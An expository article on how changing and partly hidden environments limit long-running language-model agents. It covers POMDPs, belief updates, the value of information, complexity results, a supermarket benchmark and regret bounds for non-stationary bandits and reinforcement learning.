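# How changing and partly hidden environments limit long-running autonomous agents

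## What it means for an environment to change and to be partly hidden

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Many current agents are built on a large language model, a program trained on text to produce more text, and use software tools to search the web, edit files, send messages or place orders. Some jobs take such an agent minutes, while others, such as running a shop, go on for weeks. In these longer jobs, it begins to matter that the world changes while the agent works and that the agent sees only part of it.

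Developers often test agents where neither difficulty arises. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that succeed with fixed rules, clean inputs and a frozen environment but do worse in real use. The paper tested five leading language models on a grid puzzle in which hazards could spread and the rules could change partway through, and found a clear gap between solving the plain puzzle and coping with these disturbances. The concepts for analysing that gap long predate language models and come from operations research and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

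### Acting with a full view and with a partial one

The *environment* is everything outside the agent that affects the outcome or that the agent's actions affect. Its *state* is the set of facts that determine what happens next, whether or not the agent can see them. An *observation* is the information that reaches the agent at one step. A *reward* is a number that scores how well the step went. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it knows.

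The simplest model assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define this model, the Markov decision process (MDP), by four components:

- S, the set of states;
- A, the set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s.

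Under the Markov property, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to maximising the expected undiscounted total when the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to a run of about 100 steps. There is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so an agent following it does not need to remember earlier states or track the time.

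An agent with a partial view needs memory. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but cannot tell which. If it reacted only to its latest observation, it would make the same move in every place that looks the same. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds two components to the four above: Ω, the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent has to infer the state from its past actions and observations. It can do so with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, which retains all the information from that history that is relevant to the current state. The agent can also act to gain information, as when the robot stops to ask for directions. Asking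 takes time, and a POMDP accounts for both the delay and the information gained when evaluating the action.

### What changes, and what drives the change

*Non-stationarity* is change over time in the rules that link actions to outcomes or rewards. An environment is changing in this sense only if its rules change, not just its state. When customers empty a shelf, the state of the shop changes but its rules stay the same. The rules change if customers start to buy half as much at the same price.

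*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer et al., 2022) distinguishes the *scope* of such change from its *driver*. The scope is the list of components that vary over time: the states, the available actions, the transitions, the rewards, or the way observations arise. The driver is the cause of the variation. For language-model agents, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) also includes instructions and tool interfaces in the scope, because an old command may no longer do what it did after a provider changes the tool.

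Classified by what drives it, change is *passive* if its size is statistically independent of the agent's actions, *active* if it depends on them, and *hybrid* if both kinds occur together. *ParetoBandit* (2026) presents a system that routes requests among language models, whose providers silently update the models and alter their prices. These changes are passive because the router's choices don't cause them.

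Active change is easier to misread. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues describe a robot that does one job a day in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*. Walking earns it a reward of 8. Running finishes the job sooner and earns 10, but it wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's reward for both walking and running. Because running earns a higher reward on any single day, a method that mistakes the wear for an outside event will choose running every day and worsen the damage. If each day of running cuts later rewards by 1%, a run after 23 such days earns 7.94, less than the 8 that a robot that had always walked would still earn.

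Hybrid change is probably the normal case for an agent that deals with people. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite the matching system of the ride-hailing company Lyft. Each match moves a driver and so changes the supply for the next match, while demand varies with the hour, the season and events such as concerts. They also count evolving goals and novelty as sources of change after deployment, alongside the agent's own actions and outside dynamics. Evolving goals are a matter of scope, since the reward function changes. Novelty fits less well, because an agent can meet a situation absent from its training even if the environment has not changed.

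How much the agent can know about a change also matters. *NS-Gym*, a toolkit for simulating changing environments, distinguishes detecting a change from knowing the new value of whatever changed. A self-driving system that learned from dry-weather video may flag rain as unfamiliar but have no model of how a car handles on a wet road. *EvoBelief* (2026) includes a test that gives the agent neither kind of knowledge, in which it must get past a locked door in a small grid world. A red key matches the door but never works. A blue key opens it in episodes 1 to 20, and a green key opens it in episodes 21 to 40. The agent isn't told about the switch and can learn of it only through its consequences, such as the blue key failing.

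### Change rewritten as a hidden variable

The grid world can also be described as fixed but partly hidden. The rule "blue opens the door up to episode 20, and green opens it afterwards" never changes, but the agent cannot see the part of the state that decides which half applies. Khetarpal and colleagues generalize this to processes whose transitions p(s′ | s, a, t) and rewards r(s, a, t) depend on the time t. They define a larger state ŝ = [s, t] and let the agent observe only s. The transitions p(ŝ′ | ŝ, a) and rewards r(ŝ, a) are then fixed functions of the larger state, so the changing MDP becomes an unchanging POMDP. Conversely, hidden facts about a fixed world can look like changes in its rules to an agent with a partial view.

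Time is an awkward hidden variable because it never takes the same value twice. In *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Yeung and Zhang instead treat the current regime, or "mode", as the hidden variable. A lift in an office building might have a morning-rush mode, an evening-rush mode and a quiet mode, each an ordinary MDP with its own transitions and rewards. The controller observes the lift's position and the requests for it, but has to infer the mode. The mode switches from m to n with a fixed probability X(m, n), whatever the lift does.

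Pairing every mode with every visible state converts this into a POMDP. When the agent takes action a, the pair (m, s) moves to (n, s′) with probability X(m, n) × Y(m, s, a, s′), where X is the probability of moving from mode m to mode n and Y is the probability of moving from s to s′ within mode m. The agent observes only the visible state. With M modes and N visible states, the POMDP has M × N hidden states and N observations.

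Rewriting a changing environment as a stationary one with a hidden mode makes it possible to apply POMDP methods and analyse long-run behaviour. Whether the world has changed becomes a question about a hidden state, so the agent can weigh evidence about it and take an action to check. When the morning rush returns, a learner with modes can reuse the rules it already has, while a learner that only tracks recent data has to start again. Treating the mode separately also reduces the data needed. In a traffic-light problem with 3 modes, 8 visible states and 2 actions, the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters and the equivalent general POMDP has 1,152. Choi and colleagues found that the smaller model needed substantially less data to become accurate.

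All of this depends on the hidden variable following some law that the agent can learn from its past. If each new regime is unrelated to earlier ones, the larger state [s, t] can still be defined, but every value of t occurs only once, so the agent cannot use past data to predict future rules. Choi and colleagues call learning under such lawless change "an impossible task". Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2004), in *Reinforcement learning in episodic non-stationary markovian environments*, say more cautiously that without prior knowledge the problem can be unsolvable in the worst case. Chandak and colleagues add a practical obstacle, since methods for one long, continuing POMDP generally assume that the agent can return to every state, and a health system cannot return to past years.

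Few real environments are as lawless as that, and theorists assume some regularity. They may assume that the rules drift no faster than a constant rate, stay fixed between occasional jumps, or change arbitrarily as long as the total change stays within a limit. Chandak and colleagues let the rules move but assume that the way they change is fixed. Guarantees about dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with a policy that is optimal at every moment, depend on such assumptions. Whether any of these assumptions fits a particular deployment has to be tested, and Behdin and colleagues give a reason for doubt. Under what they call the big world hypothesis, a real environment is more complex than any agent inside it can represent. If so, some situations will fall outside any list of regimes a designer draws up.

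### How a language-model agent fits the model

Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". In each turn of the loop, software around the model assembles a text from the instructions, the task and a record of earlier steps. The model reads this text and writes either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. Tools carry out the agent's actions and deliver its observations. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly models such an agent as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with two additions: a set of tools with an interface, and an explicit memory with a rule for updating it.

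The memory is necessary because the model retains nothing from one call to the next, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Everything the model can learn about the job must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Long jobs overflow that window. The research agent in *Context engineering* (He, 2026), for example, has to read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens (word fragments) each, or some 329,000 tokens in total. It reads them in two batches, with a note after each. Recall also worsens as the window fills, well before the window is full.

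Developers respond by having the model summarise the text so far and continue from the summary, deleting old tool results that the agent can fetch again, and letting the agent write notes to files outside the context window. Without such notes, the agent starts a new session with no memory of the last one.

A language-model agent therefore cannot see some of the environment's state, and its context window leaves out some of its own past. Anthropic warns that summarizing that past can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. If a summary omits a failed delivery, for example, the agent can no longer use that failure as evidence.

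Drift makes the stored text unreliable. Run and Ding survey agents whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed in use, so the agents can adapt only through the text in the window. After a change, that text mixes records of the old rules with records of the new ones. A note that was accurate last week may now mislead, and may become useful again if the old regime returns. Run and Ding observe that the hidden-variable rewriting justifies treating the regime as unknown but leaves open how to manage a finite window under drift. Agents often don't face this problem in benchmarks. *AdMem* (2026) points out that benchmarks typically give each task its own independent environment, whereas in real use the environment usually does not reset between tasks.

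### A supplier that may turn unreliable

Suppose a shop agent places orders with one supplier. Each order has a 5% chance of failing if the supplier is reliable and a 20% chance if it is unreliable. Before each order, a reliable supplier has a 1% chance of becoming unreliable, and an unreliable one stays that way. The agent sees only whether each order succeeds or fails.

| Supplier's condition | Reliable at the next order | Unreliable at the next order | Chance that an order fails |
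|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 99% | 1% | 5% |
| Unreliable | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Someone who tracks only the orders faces a changing environment, in which the failure rate jumps from 5% to 20% at an unknown moment. If the state includes the supplier's condition, the same table describes one fixed POMDP with two hidden states and two observations. The change is passive because the 1% chance of it stays the same whatever the agent orders. If late payments by the shop raised that chance to 3%, the change would be partly active.

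A supplier that starts out reliable is more likely than not to have become unreliable by about the 69th order. The order results are only weak evidence of whether it has. In twenty orders, a reliable supplier fails once on average and an unreliable one four times, but the reliable supplier still fails two or more times in about 26% of such runs, and the unreliable one fails at most once in about 7%.

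The example is also easier than most real cases, because a designer can list every possible condition in advance, along with both failure rates and the chance of a switch. A real supplier might start delivering the wrong goods on time, and an agent that checked only for delivery would record each of those orders as a success.

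## Acting on an incomplete view

### Updating a belief

The shop agent cannot see whether its supplier is reliable, but it can hold a probability and revise it after every order. In any POMDP the revision has two steps. *Prediction* allows for what may have happened to the state since the last observation. *Correction* then weighs the new observation by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o, it calculates:

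- prediction: b⁻(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summed over every old state s;
- correction: b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b⁻(s′) / Σ O(x, a, o) b⁻(x), summed over every possible state x.

The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that after its last order the agent put the chance that the supplier is unreliable at 9.1%. The prediction step adds the 1% chance that a reliable supplier has since become unreliable, which brings the belief to 10%. The next order fails. The probability that the supplier is unreliable and the order fails is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020, and the probability that the supplier is reliable and the order fails is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The new belief is 0.020 / 0.065, or about 31%. A second failure in a row would raise it to about 65%. A success changes the belief less, because both kinds of supplier usually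 deliver. Starting from 31%, the agent needs 13 successful orders in a row to bring the belief back under 10%.

An agent that skipped the prediction step would treat the supplier's condition as permanent. If it started with a 10% estimate that the supplier was unreliable and then saw 100 successes, its estimate would fall to about 4 in a billion. If the supplier then became unreliable, the agent would need about 140 orders, assuming failures came at the average rate, before it thought this more likely than not. With the prediction step, the estimate never falls below about 5% during a streak of successes, and the agent needs fewer than 20 orders to reach the same conclusion.

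The update only works if the agent knows T and O. If unreliable suppliers actually failed 8% of the time instead of 20%, the correct result after the failed order would be 15%, and the agent couldn't detect the error from its arithmetic. A language-model agent usually doesn't have these probabilities and at best keeps a rough verbal equivalent in its notes.

### Paying for information

The agent can also use its belief to calculate how much a check is worth. Suppose a failed order costs the shop 1,000, and a backup supplier that never fails charges 100 extra. Failures by the regular supplier then cost the shop an average of 50 per order if the supplier is reliable and 200 if it is not. If the agent believes there is a 31% chance that the supplier is unreliable, the expected cost is about 96 per order. This is slightly less than the backup's 100, so the agent stays with the regular supplier.

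Now suppose a phone call would reveal the supplier's condition. In 69% of cases the agent would learn that the supplier is reliable and keep it, at a cost of 50. In the other 31% it would switch to the backup, at a cost of 100. The average cost falls to about 65, so the call is worth up to 31 for this order alone, and more if the answer also guides later orders.

An agent that treats its best guess as fact would never make the call. It would assume the supplier is reliable and expect a cost of 50 whether or not it called. Information has value only if some possible answer would change the agent's action, and an agent that assumes the supplier is reliable doesn't plan for any other answer. For the same reason, if the backup charges 250 extra, the call is worthless even to an agent that accounts for uncertainty, because that agent would keep the regular supplier whatever it learned.

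An agent must also decide how much information to gather before acting. In a classroom problem from MIT's *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains* (2023), an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random loses 45 on average. If the agent listens once and opens the other door, it still loses an average of 6.5, not counting the listening penalty, because opening a door has a positive expected reward only when the agent is more than 91% sure it is safe. Hearing two roars from the same side makes the agent 97% sure. If it listens until one side leads by two roars, its average net gain is 4.0. Waiting for a lead of three raises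 the gain to 5.2, after about 4.2 listens on average.

### How hard the problem is in general

With two hidden states, the belief is a single number, and a computer can work out the best action for each value on a fine grid. Each further state adds a dimension, so the grid grows exponentially with the number of states. Planning for each possible history instead of each belief is no better, because twenty orders allow about a million sequences of successes and failures, and each extra order doubles the count.

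Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that there is probably no general way to avoid this growth. If the agent sees the whole state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, planning over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers expect such problems to take more than polynomial time. Even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent limited to polynomial time and memory during the run most likely could not follow an optimal policy.

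Planning with no observations is easier than planning with a partial view, because the agent needs only a fixed list of actions rather than a response to every history it might encounter. The problem is still NP-complete, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

These results assume that the agent already knows all the probabilities. The 1987 proof also applies only to finding policies that are optimal or extremely close to optimal. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that this leaves room for approximations, but that later proofs showed it is also hard to find a policy within a constant amount of optimal. Finding the best policy with a short description is somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this problem in a class below PSPACE but still well above what computers can solve efficiently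 in general.

When a run has no fixed end, some planning questions become undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) studied agents that have only probabilistic information about the state and run for an infinite or indefinite time. They proved that whether any policy reaches a given level of reward is undecidable for these agents. For undiscounted rewards, approximate answers are undecidable too.

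Discounting makes approximation possible because rewards far in the future count for little. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, everything after step 459 adds less than 1 to a possible total of 100. An agent can therefore plan for a finite number of steps and lose little reward, although it must then solve the finite problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied. An agent deployed for 180 days has a finite problem even without discounting.

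An agent that has to learn the rules by trial faces a separate obstacle. In general, the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps in each attempt, however much computing power it has. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a combination lock. The agent starts on a hidden "good" track and stays there only if it picks the one correct action at each step. Any mistake moves it to a "bad" track for the rest of the attempt. Both tracks look identical until the last step, when the good one gives a reward of 1 and the bad one gives nothing. If the agent chooses among ten actions at each of nine steps, there are a billion combinations, and it has to try a large share of them to have an even chance of success, because an attempt with eight correct actions looks the same as one with none.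 If the agent could see after each action whether it was correct, 90 attempts would be enough.

### When observations reveal enough

Liu and colleagues exclude such locks by assuming that the environment is *weakly revealing*, which means that any two mixtures of hidden states with no state in common produce different distributions of observations. A number α measures how clearly the observations distinguish the mixtures. Under this condition, an agent can learn a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and in 1/α.

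Their method keeps every model of the environment that fits the data almost as well as the best one does. It selects the model with the highest predicted reward, follows that model's best policy for one episode and adds the result to the data. If the prediction was too high, the episode tends to produce evidence against the model. Liu and colleagues also prove that the number of episodes must grow as α shrinks, so learning from weak evidence is unavoidably slower. When only a sequence of m observations reveals the state, the number of episodes can rise exponentially with m. Ten actions with m = 4 may require on the order of 1,000 episodes.

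That result limits the number of episodes but not the computation, because the method still has to solve the planning problem described above. Golowich and colleagues address the computation with a similar condition, *observability*, which requires that if two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict differ by at least c times that amount. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a c of at least 1/2. For the supplier, c is 0.15, the difference between the two failure rates, and for the combination lock it is 0.

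When c is above 0, an incorrect starting belief matters less as observations arrive. Golowich and colleagues prove that after t steps, the average gap between the correct belief and one that started from a uniform guess is at most S × (1 − c⁴)^t, where S is the number of states. A near-optimal policy can therefore rely on a window of recent actions and observations whose length grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. This is encouraging for agents with a limited context window, provided the recent text is informative about the present state.

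The guarantee can be very loose. In the supplier example, it ensures that an agent starting from 50% will come within 5 percentage points of the correct belief, on average, only after about 5,900 orders. A few dozen orders are typically enough while the supplier stays reliable.

With short windows, planning takes *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. A problem of size 1,000 might take 10^30 steps instead of 10^301. Even 10^30 steps is far too many in practice, and Golowich and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about computation, that no method can do substantially better on all observable problems. Their companion paper, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), extends the planning result to agents that do not know the rules, with a quasi-polynomial limit on both computing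 time and the number of episodes.

A hardness proof rules out an efficient method that works for every problem in a class, but many problems in the class may still be easy. The supplier problem belongs to the PSPACE-complete class, yet a laptop can solve it to any useful accuracy. The proofs also use unusual constructions. Golowich and colleagues examined the simpler of the 1987 reductions and found that its agent receives no information about the hidden state, whereas a real shop produces receipts, complaints and stock counts. Designers often have some control over what information the agent receives. They may not be able to change how a supplier behaves, but they can give the agent access to delivery records.

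The favourable theorems also leave ordinary cases unresolved. Observability requires at least as many kinds of observation as hidden states. The learning guarantees that rely on it assume that the agent can repeat the task many times under the same rules, which an agent running a shop once for six months can't do.

### Limited training as a hidden state

An agent that sees the whole state can still face a partly hidden problem if its training was limited. Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, explains this with a guessing game. The agent sees an image and has to name what it shows. A correct answer ends the episode, and a wrong one brings a penalty and another guess at the same image. Each image has one true label, so nothing about the current state is hidden, and with unlimited training the best policy would give that label.

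With limited training, the agent may be unsure about a new image. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to "T-shirt" and 40% to "coat". A standard reinforcement-learning policy always gives the same answer to the same image, so in 40% of such cases it keeps answering "T-shirt" and never gets it right. An agent that remembers its failed guess and moves on to "coat" needs 1.4 guesses on average. An agent without memory could also avoid getting stuck by choosing between the two answers at random, and would need about 2 guesses on average with the best choice of probabilities. Ghosh describes the same failure in mazes that the agent sees from above, where the trained agent walks into a wall, sees that it has not moved and tries the same step again.

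Here, the agent does not know which environment it is in. The training data D are consistent with many possible environments M, and a distribution P(M | D) describes the agent's uncertainty about them. Ghosh imagines that each episode places the agent in an environment drawn from this distribution. The agent sees the state s but not M, so the task is a POMDP. Ghosh calls it the *epistemic POMDP* because the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, not from chance. An agent generalises as well as its training data allow exactly when it maximises expected reward in this POMDP. It may therefore have to remember what it has observed, run tests and give up some reward to gain information, even when it can see the full state.

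P(M | D) is impossible to calculate exactly in most interesting problems. Ghosh and his co-workers approximated it with resampled training data in an algorithm called LEEP, which generalised better than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, in four games from the Procgen benchmark. A language-model agent has one advantage over the policies in these examples because its failed attempts remain in the context window, so it can try something else. But when it starts work in a new shop, it too doesn't know how the customers respond to prices, even if it can read every price and sale.

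### A supermarket run on partial information

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how language-model agents handle such a shop. Seven models each ran a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days, with demand based on real grocery records. The store started with 30,000 in cash, paid 600 a day in rent and had shelf space for 40 of 96 products, each available from five suppliers. The agent could use tools to look up stock, sales, supplier quotes, return rates, customer ratings and news. It could not see each supplier's quality score or how much each news item affected demand or costs.

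For comparison, Zhang and colleagues wrote an "oracle" policy, a set of fixed rules that reads these hidden numbers directly. It always buys from the highest-quality supplier and breaks ties by choosing the lower price.

| Operator | Days survived | Final net worth | Units sold | Units returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle policy | 180 | 131,510 | 267,998 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 136,405 | 6.5% |
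| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 164,417 | 8.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 | 86,214 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 | 23,521 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 71 | 1,183 | 35,622 | 10.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 | 7,016 | 13.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 | 11,305 | 10.3% |

Only two of the seven models lasted the full period, and all seven finished with less than the starting cash. The table gives each model's best run among the prompting methods tried, so a typical run was probably worse. Rent explains much of the poor results, since it came to 108,000 over 180 days. Before rent, GPT-5.5's store gained roughly 102,000 over the starting cash, and the oracle's gained about 210,000.

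Some of this difference was unavoidable for an agent that could not read the hidden numbers. To learn about a supplier's quality, the agent had to buy from it, sell the goods and wait for returns and reviews, so some purchases were bound to be bad. Suppliers also changed over time, so old evidence could become outdated. The agents could read each news item but not the strength of its effect, which the oracle used to scale its orders up or down.

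The agents could still have learned a good deal about supplier quality. GPT-5.5's store sold about 23 units a day of each product that sold. At that rate, a week's sales of one product from one supplier would be about 160 units. Customers would return about 3 of them at the oracle's return rate of 2%, and about 16 at a rate of 10%, a large enough difference to tell a good supplier from a poor one. Yet across all the language-model runs, the agents chose the best-quality supplier for only 21.5% of order lines, hardly more than the 20% expected from picking one of the five at random. They chose the cheapest for 55.6%.

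Other losses had little to do with hidden information. Zhang and colleagues estimated the most profitable price of each product from sales and cost records that the agents could see. The oracle's prices were on average 2% away from that estimate and GPT-5.5's were 18% away, the closest of any language model. The oracle ordered or repriced 38 products a day, and the language models between 1 and 8. The language models missed 33% to 88% of cases where a product was selling strongly or had run out, although the stock and sales tools showed both.

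Failure to look things up explains only some of these mistakes. Grok-4.3 never gathered all the relevant evidence before an order or price change, but GPT-5.5 did so 97% of the time and still set poor prices, so the strongest agent's main weakness was in using evidence it already had. The diagnostic scores show where the runs went wrong but do not measure how much each mistake affected the results.

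The oracle also had advantages unrelated to hidden facts. Zhang and colleagues tuned its settings in the simulated store, and it had no context window to overflow. However, it is not an optimal policy, so a better one might widen the gap. They report no run of the same rules without the hidden numbers. That version could choose suppliers by their return rates and treat all news as neutral. The difference between its profit and the full oracle's would give an upper estimate of how much profit the missing information accounts for, since a cleverer policy might infer some of that information from the visible records.

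## Learning in an environment that keeps changing

The belief update in the supplier example used known probabilities. An agent that estimates them from its own records must decide how far back to look. Using only a few recent records lets chance distort the estimate, but using many makes it out of date.

### How much of the past to trust

Suppose a shop agent wants to know what share of visitors buy a product at its current price. It averages the last W visits, counting a sale as 1 and no sale as 0. If a single observation has noise (a standard deviation) of s, the average has a random error of about s/√W. If the true share moves by at most d from one visit to the next, old records can pull the average off by up to about dW. The total error is then roughly

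error(W) = s/√W + dW.

The first term falls as the window W grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −s/(2W^(3/2)) + d, equals zero, which gives

best W = (s/2d)^(2/3), with an error of about 1.89 × (s²d)^(1/3).

In a shop with 100 visitors a day, a drift of one percentage point a day gives d = 0.0001. If a sale is as likely as not, the noise is s = 0.5. The best window is then about 184 visits, or less than two days of trade, and the error is about 0.055. Using the last 20 visits or the last 1,000 instead would roughly double the error.

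Because the error grows with the cube root of d, drift eight times faster doubles the best error to 0.11 and cuts the best window to 46 visits. More frequent observation reduces the error. With 800 visitors a day and the same daily drift as before, the original error halves to about 0.028. Waiting longer doesn't help, because using records more than two days old increases the error.

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) traces this trade-off in learning theory back to 1991. It cites a 1998 result showing that the best guaranteed error for programs that learn to sort data into two classes also grows with the cube root of the drift per step. No method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

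The formula for the best window requires d, which an agent rarely knows, but Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm works without it. The algorithm starts with the newest observation and repeatedly compares the estimate from the latest r observations with the one from the latest 2r. It doubles the window as long as the two estimates differ by no more than chance would explain. When they differ by more, it stops and uses r. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window guarantees, although the constant is large because the proof multiplies the statistical part of the error by 21.

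### Loss against a moving target

Mazzetto and Upfal's learner receives every observation whatever it does. A shop agent that charges 10 for a product learns how customers respond to 10, but not how they would respond to 12. The standard model of this difficulty is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent chooses one of K actions at each of T steps and sees only the reward of the action it chose. If μ_t(k) is the expected reward of action k at step t, and a_t is the agent's choice, its dynamic regret is the expected value of

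Σ [max over k of μ_t(k) − μ_t(a_t)], summed over all T steps.

An easier standard, static regret, compares the agent with the best single action for the whole run, so it can hide poor adaptation. If one price is best in the first half of the run and another is best by the same margin in the second half, an agent that always charges the first price has no static regret, even though it earns less than it could for half the run.

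No agent can keep its dynamic regret low if rewards can change without limit. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) therefore limits the total change to a *variation budget* V. The total is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any action's expected reward at that step. Rewards can drift slowly or make a few large jumps within this limit. The paper proves that for every policy, some sequence of rewards within the budget causes a dynamic regret of at least order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where K is the number of actions and T is the number of steps.

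The argument, which *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) sets out compactly, divides the run into blocks that each hold a new problem:

1. Each block lasts B steps. One action has an expected reward of ½ + ε and the others have ½. The environment draws the good action afresh for every block, so nothing the agent learned earlier helps.
2. To distinguish a reward of ½ + ε from ½, the agent must try an action about 1/ε² times, or K/ε² times for all K actions. If ε = √(K/B), this takes the whole block. The agent therefore chooses wrongly for much of the block and loses about εB = √(KB).
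3. There are T/B blocks, so the total loss is about T × √(K/B). Shorter blocks cause a larger loss.
4. The budget limits how short the blocks can be. Each new block changes expected rewards by at most ε, so the run uses at most εT/B of the budget. Setting this equal to V gives B = K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3) and a total loss of (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Besbes and colleagues proved that an agent can match this limit, up to a factor logarithmic in K, by running a standard bandit algorithm and discarding everything it has learned at fixed intervals. With two prices, 5,000 customers and a budget of 3, the agent would restart about every 157 customers. In their simulations with that budget, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67.

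Dividing the total by T gives an average loss per step of order (KV/T)^(1/3). V/T is the drift per step, so the loss grows with the cube root of the drift, as the error did in the window calculation.

| Environment | Order of total worst-case loss | Average loss per step in a run 1,000 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules never change | √(KT) | About 32 times smaller |
| Total change stays at V, however long the run | (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 10 times smaller |
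| Drift continues at v per step, so V = vT | (Kv)^(1/3) × T | The same |

In the last case, a longer run brings the agent no closer to the best possible performance, because it always has something to relearn. The environment would have to drift eight times more slowly to halve the average loss.

Clearer observations remove only part of the loss. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that when noise is low, an agent loses less while estimating an action's value, but it still loses some reward by monitoring actions that may improve while it isn't trying them. A shop that buys only from supplier A can have perfect records of A's deliveries and still not know that supplier B has become better, so it has to keep placing some orders with B.

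Settling for a "good enough" reward helps more. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) counts only the shortfall below that level, in a setting where some action always reaches it. If the rules never change, the total shortfall can stay below a fixed limit however long the run lasts. A single change makes this impossible in general. With L ≥ 2 stretches of fixed rules, the best achievable total shortfall is of order L × log T. That is still far less than the dynamic regret in the table, and the average shortfall per step tends to zero as long as changes are rare.

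### When actions also change the state

A bandit agent's choices don't affect the situation it faces next. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, extended the analysis to Markov decision processes, where they do. Their agent works in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, and the variation budget Δ covers changes in the transition probabilities as well as in the rewards. Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, also discards what it has learned on a schedule. Up to logarithmic factors, its dynamic regret is at most of order

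S^(1/3) × A^(1/3) × Δ^(1/3) × H × T^(2/3),

where T is the total number of steps. They also proved a lower bound for every algorithm, which is the same except that H^(2/3) replaces H. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the two differ by a factor of 10. The proof again divides the run into segments, each with a new and difficult decision process.

The worst-case loss therefore still grows with the cube root of the drift, but it now also grows with the cube root of the number of states, so a thousand times as many states means ten times the loss. In a test on a version of the combination lock with abrupt changes, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same learner without restarts.

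The restart schedule has to suit the amount of change in the environment. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), which studies what an agent with limited memory should retain, calculates the regret from restarting at fixed intervals. If the restarts coincide with the changes, three changes double the statistical part of the regret. Each change that falls between restarts causes the agent to mix old and new records, which can add a loss proportional to the interval between restarts.

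An agent that doesn't know Δ in advance can't set the timetable correctly. Mao and colleagues offer a version of their algorithm that tries different timetables, but this adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduces a method called MASTER, which aims to avoid that extra term. MASTER runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, scheduled for different lengths of time, and always follows the copy with the shortest scheduled run. Short runs are meant to reveal large changes quickly, and long runs to reveal small ones. If the rewards differ too much from what the copies predict, MASTER starts again. Its stated regret bound is the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T, where L is the number of stretches with fixed rules, and it doesn't need to know L or Δ.

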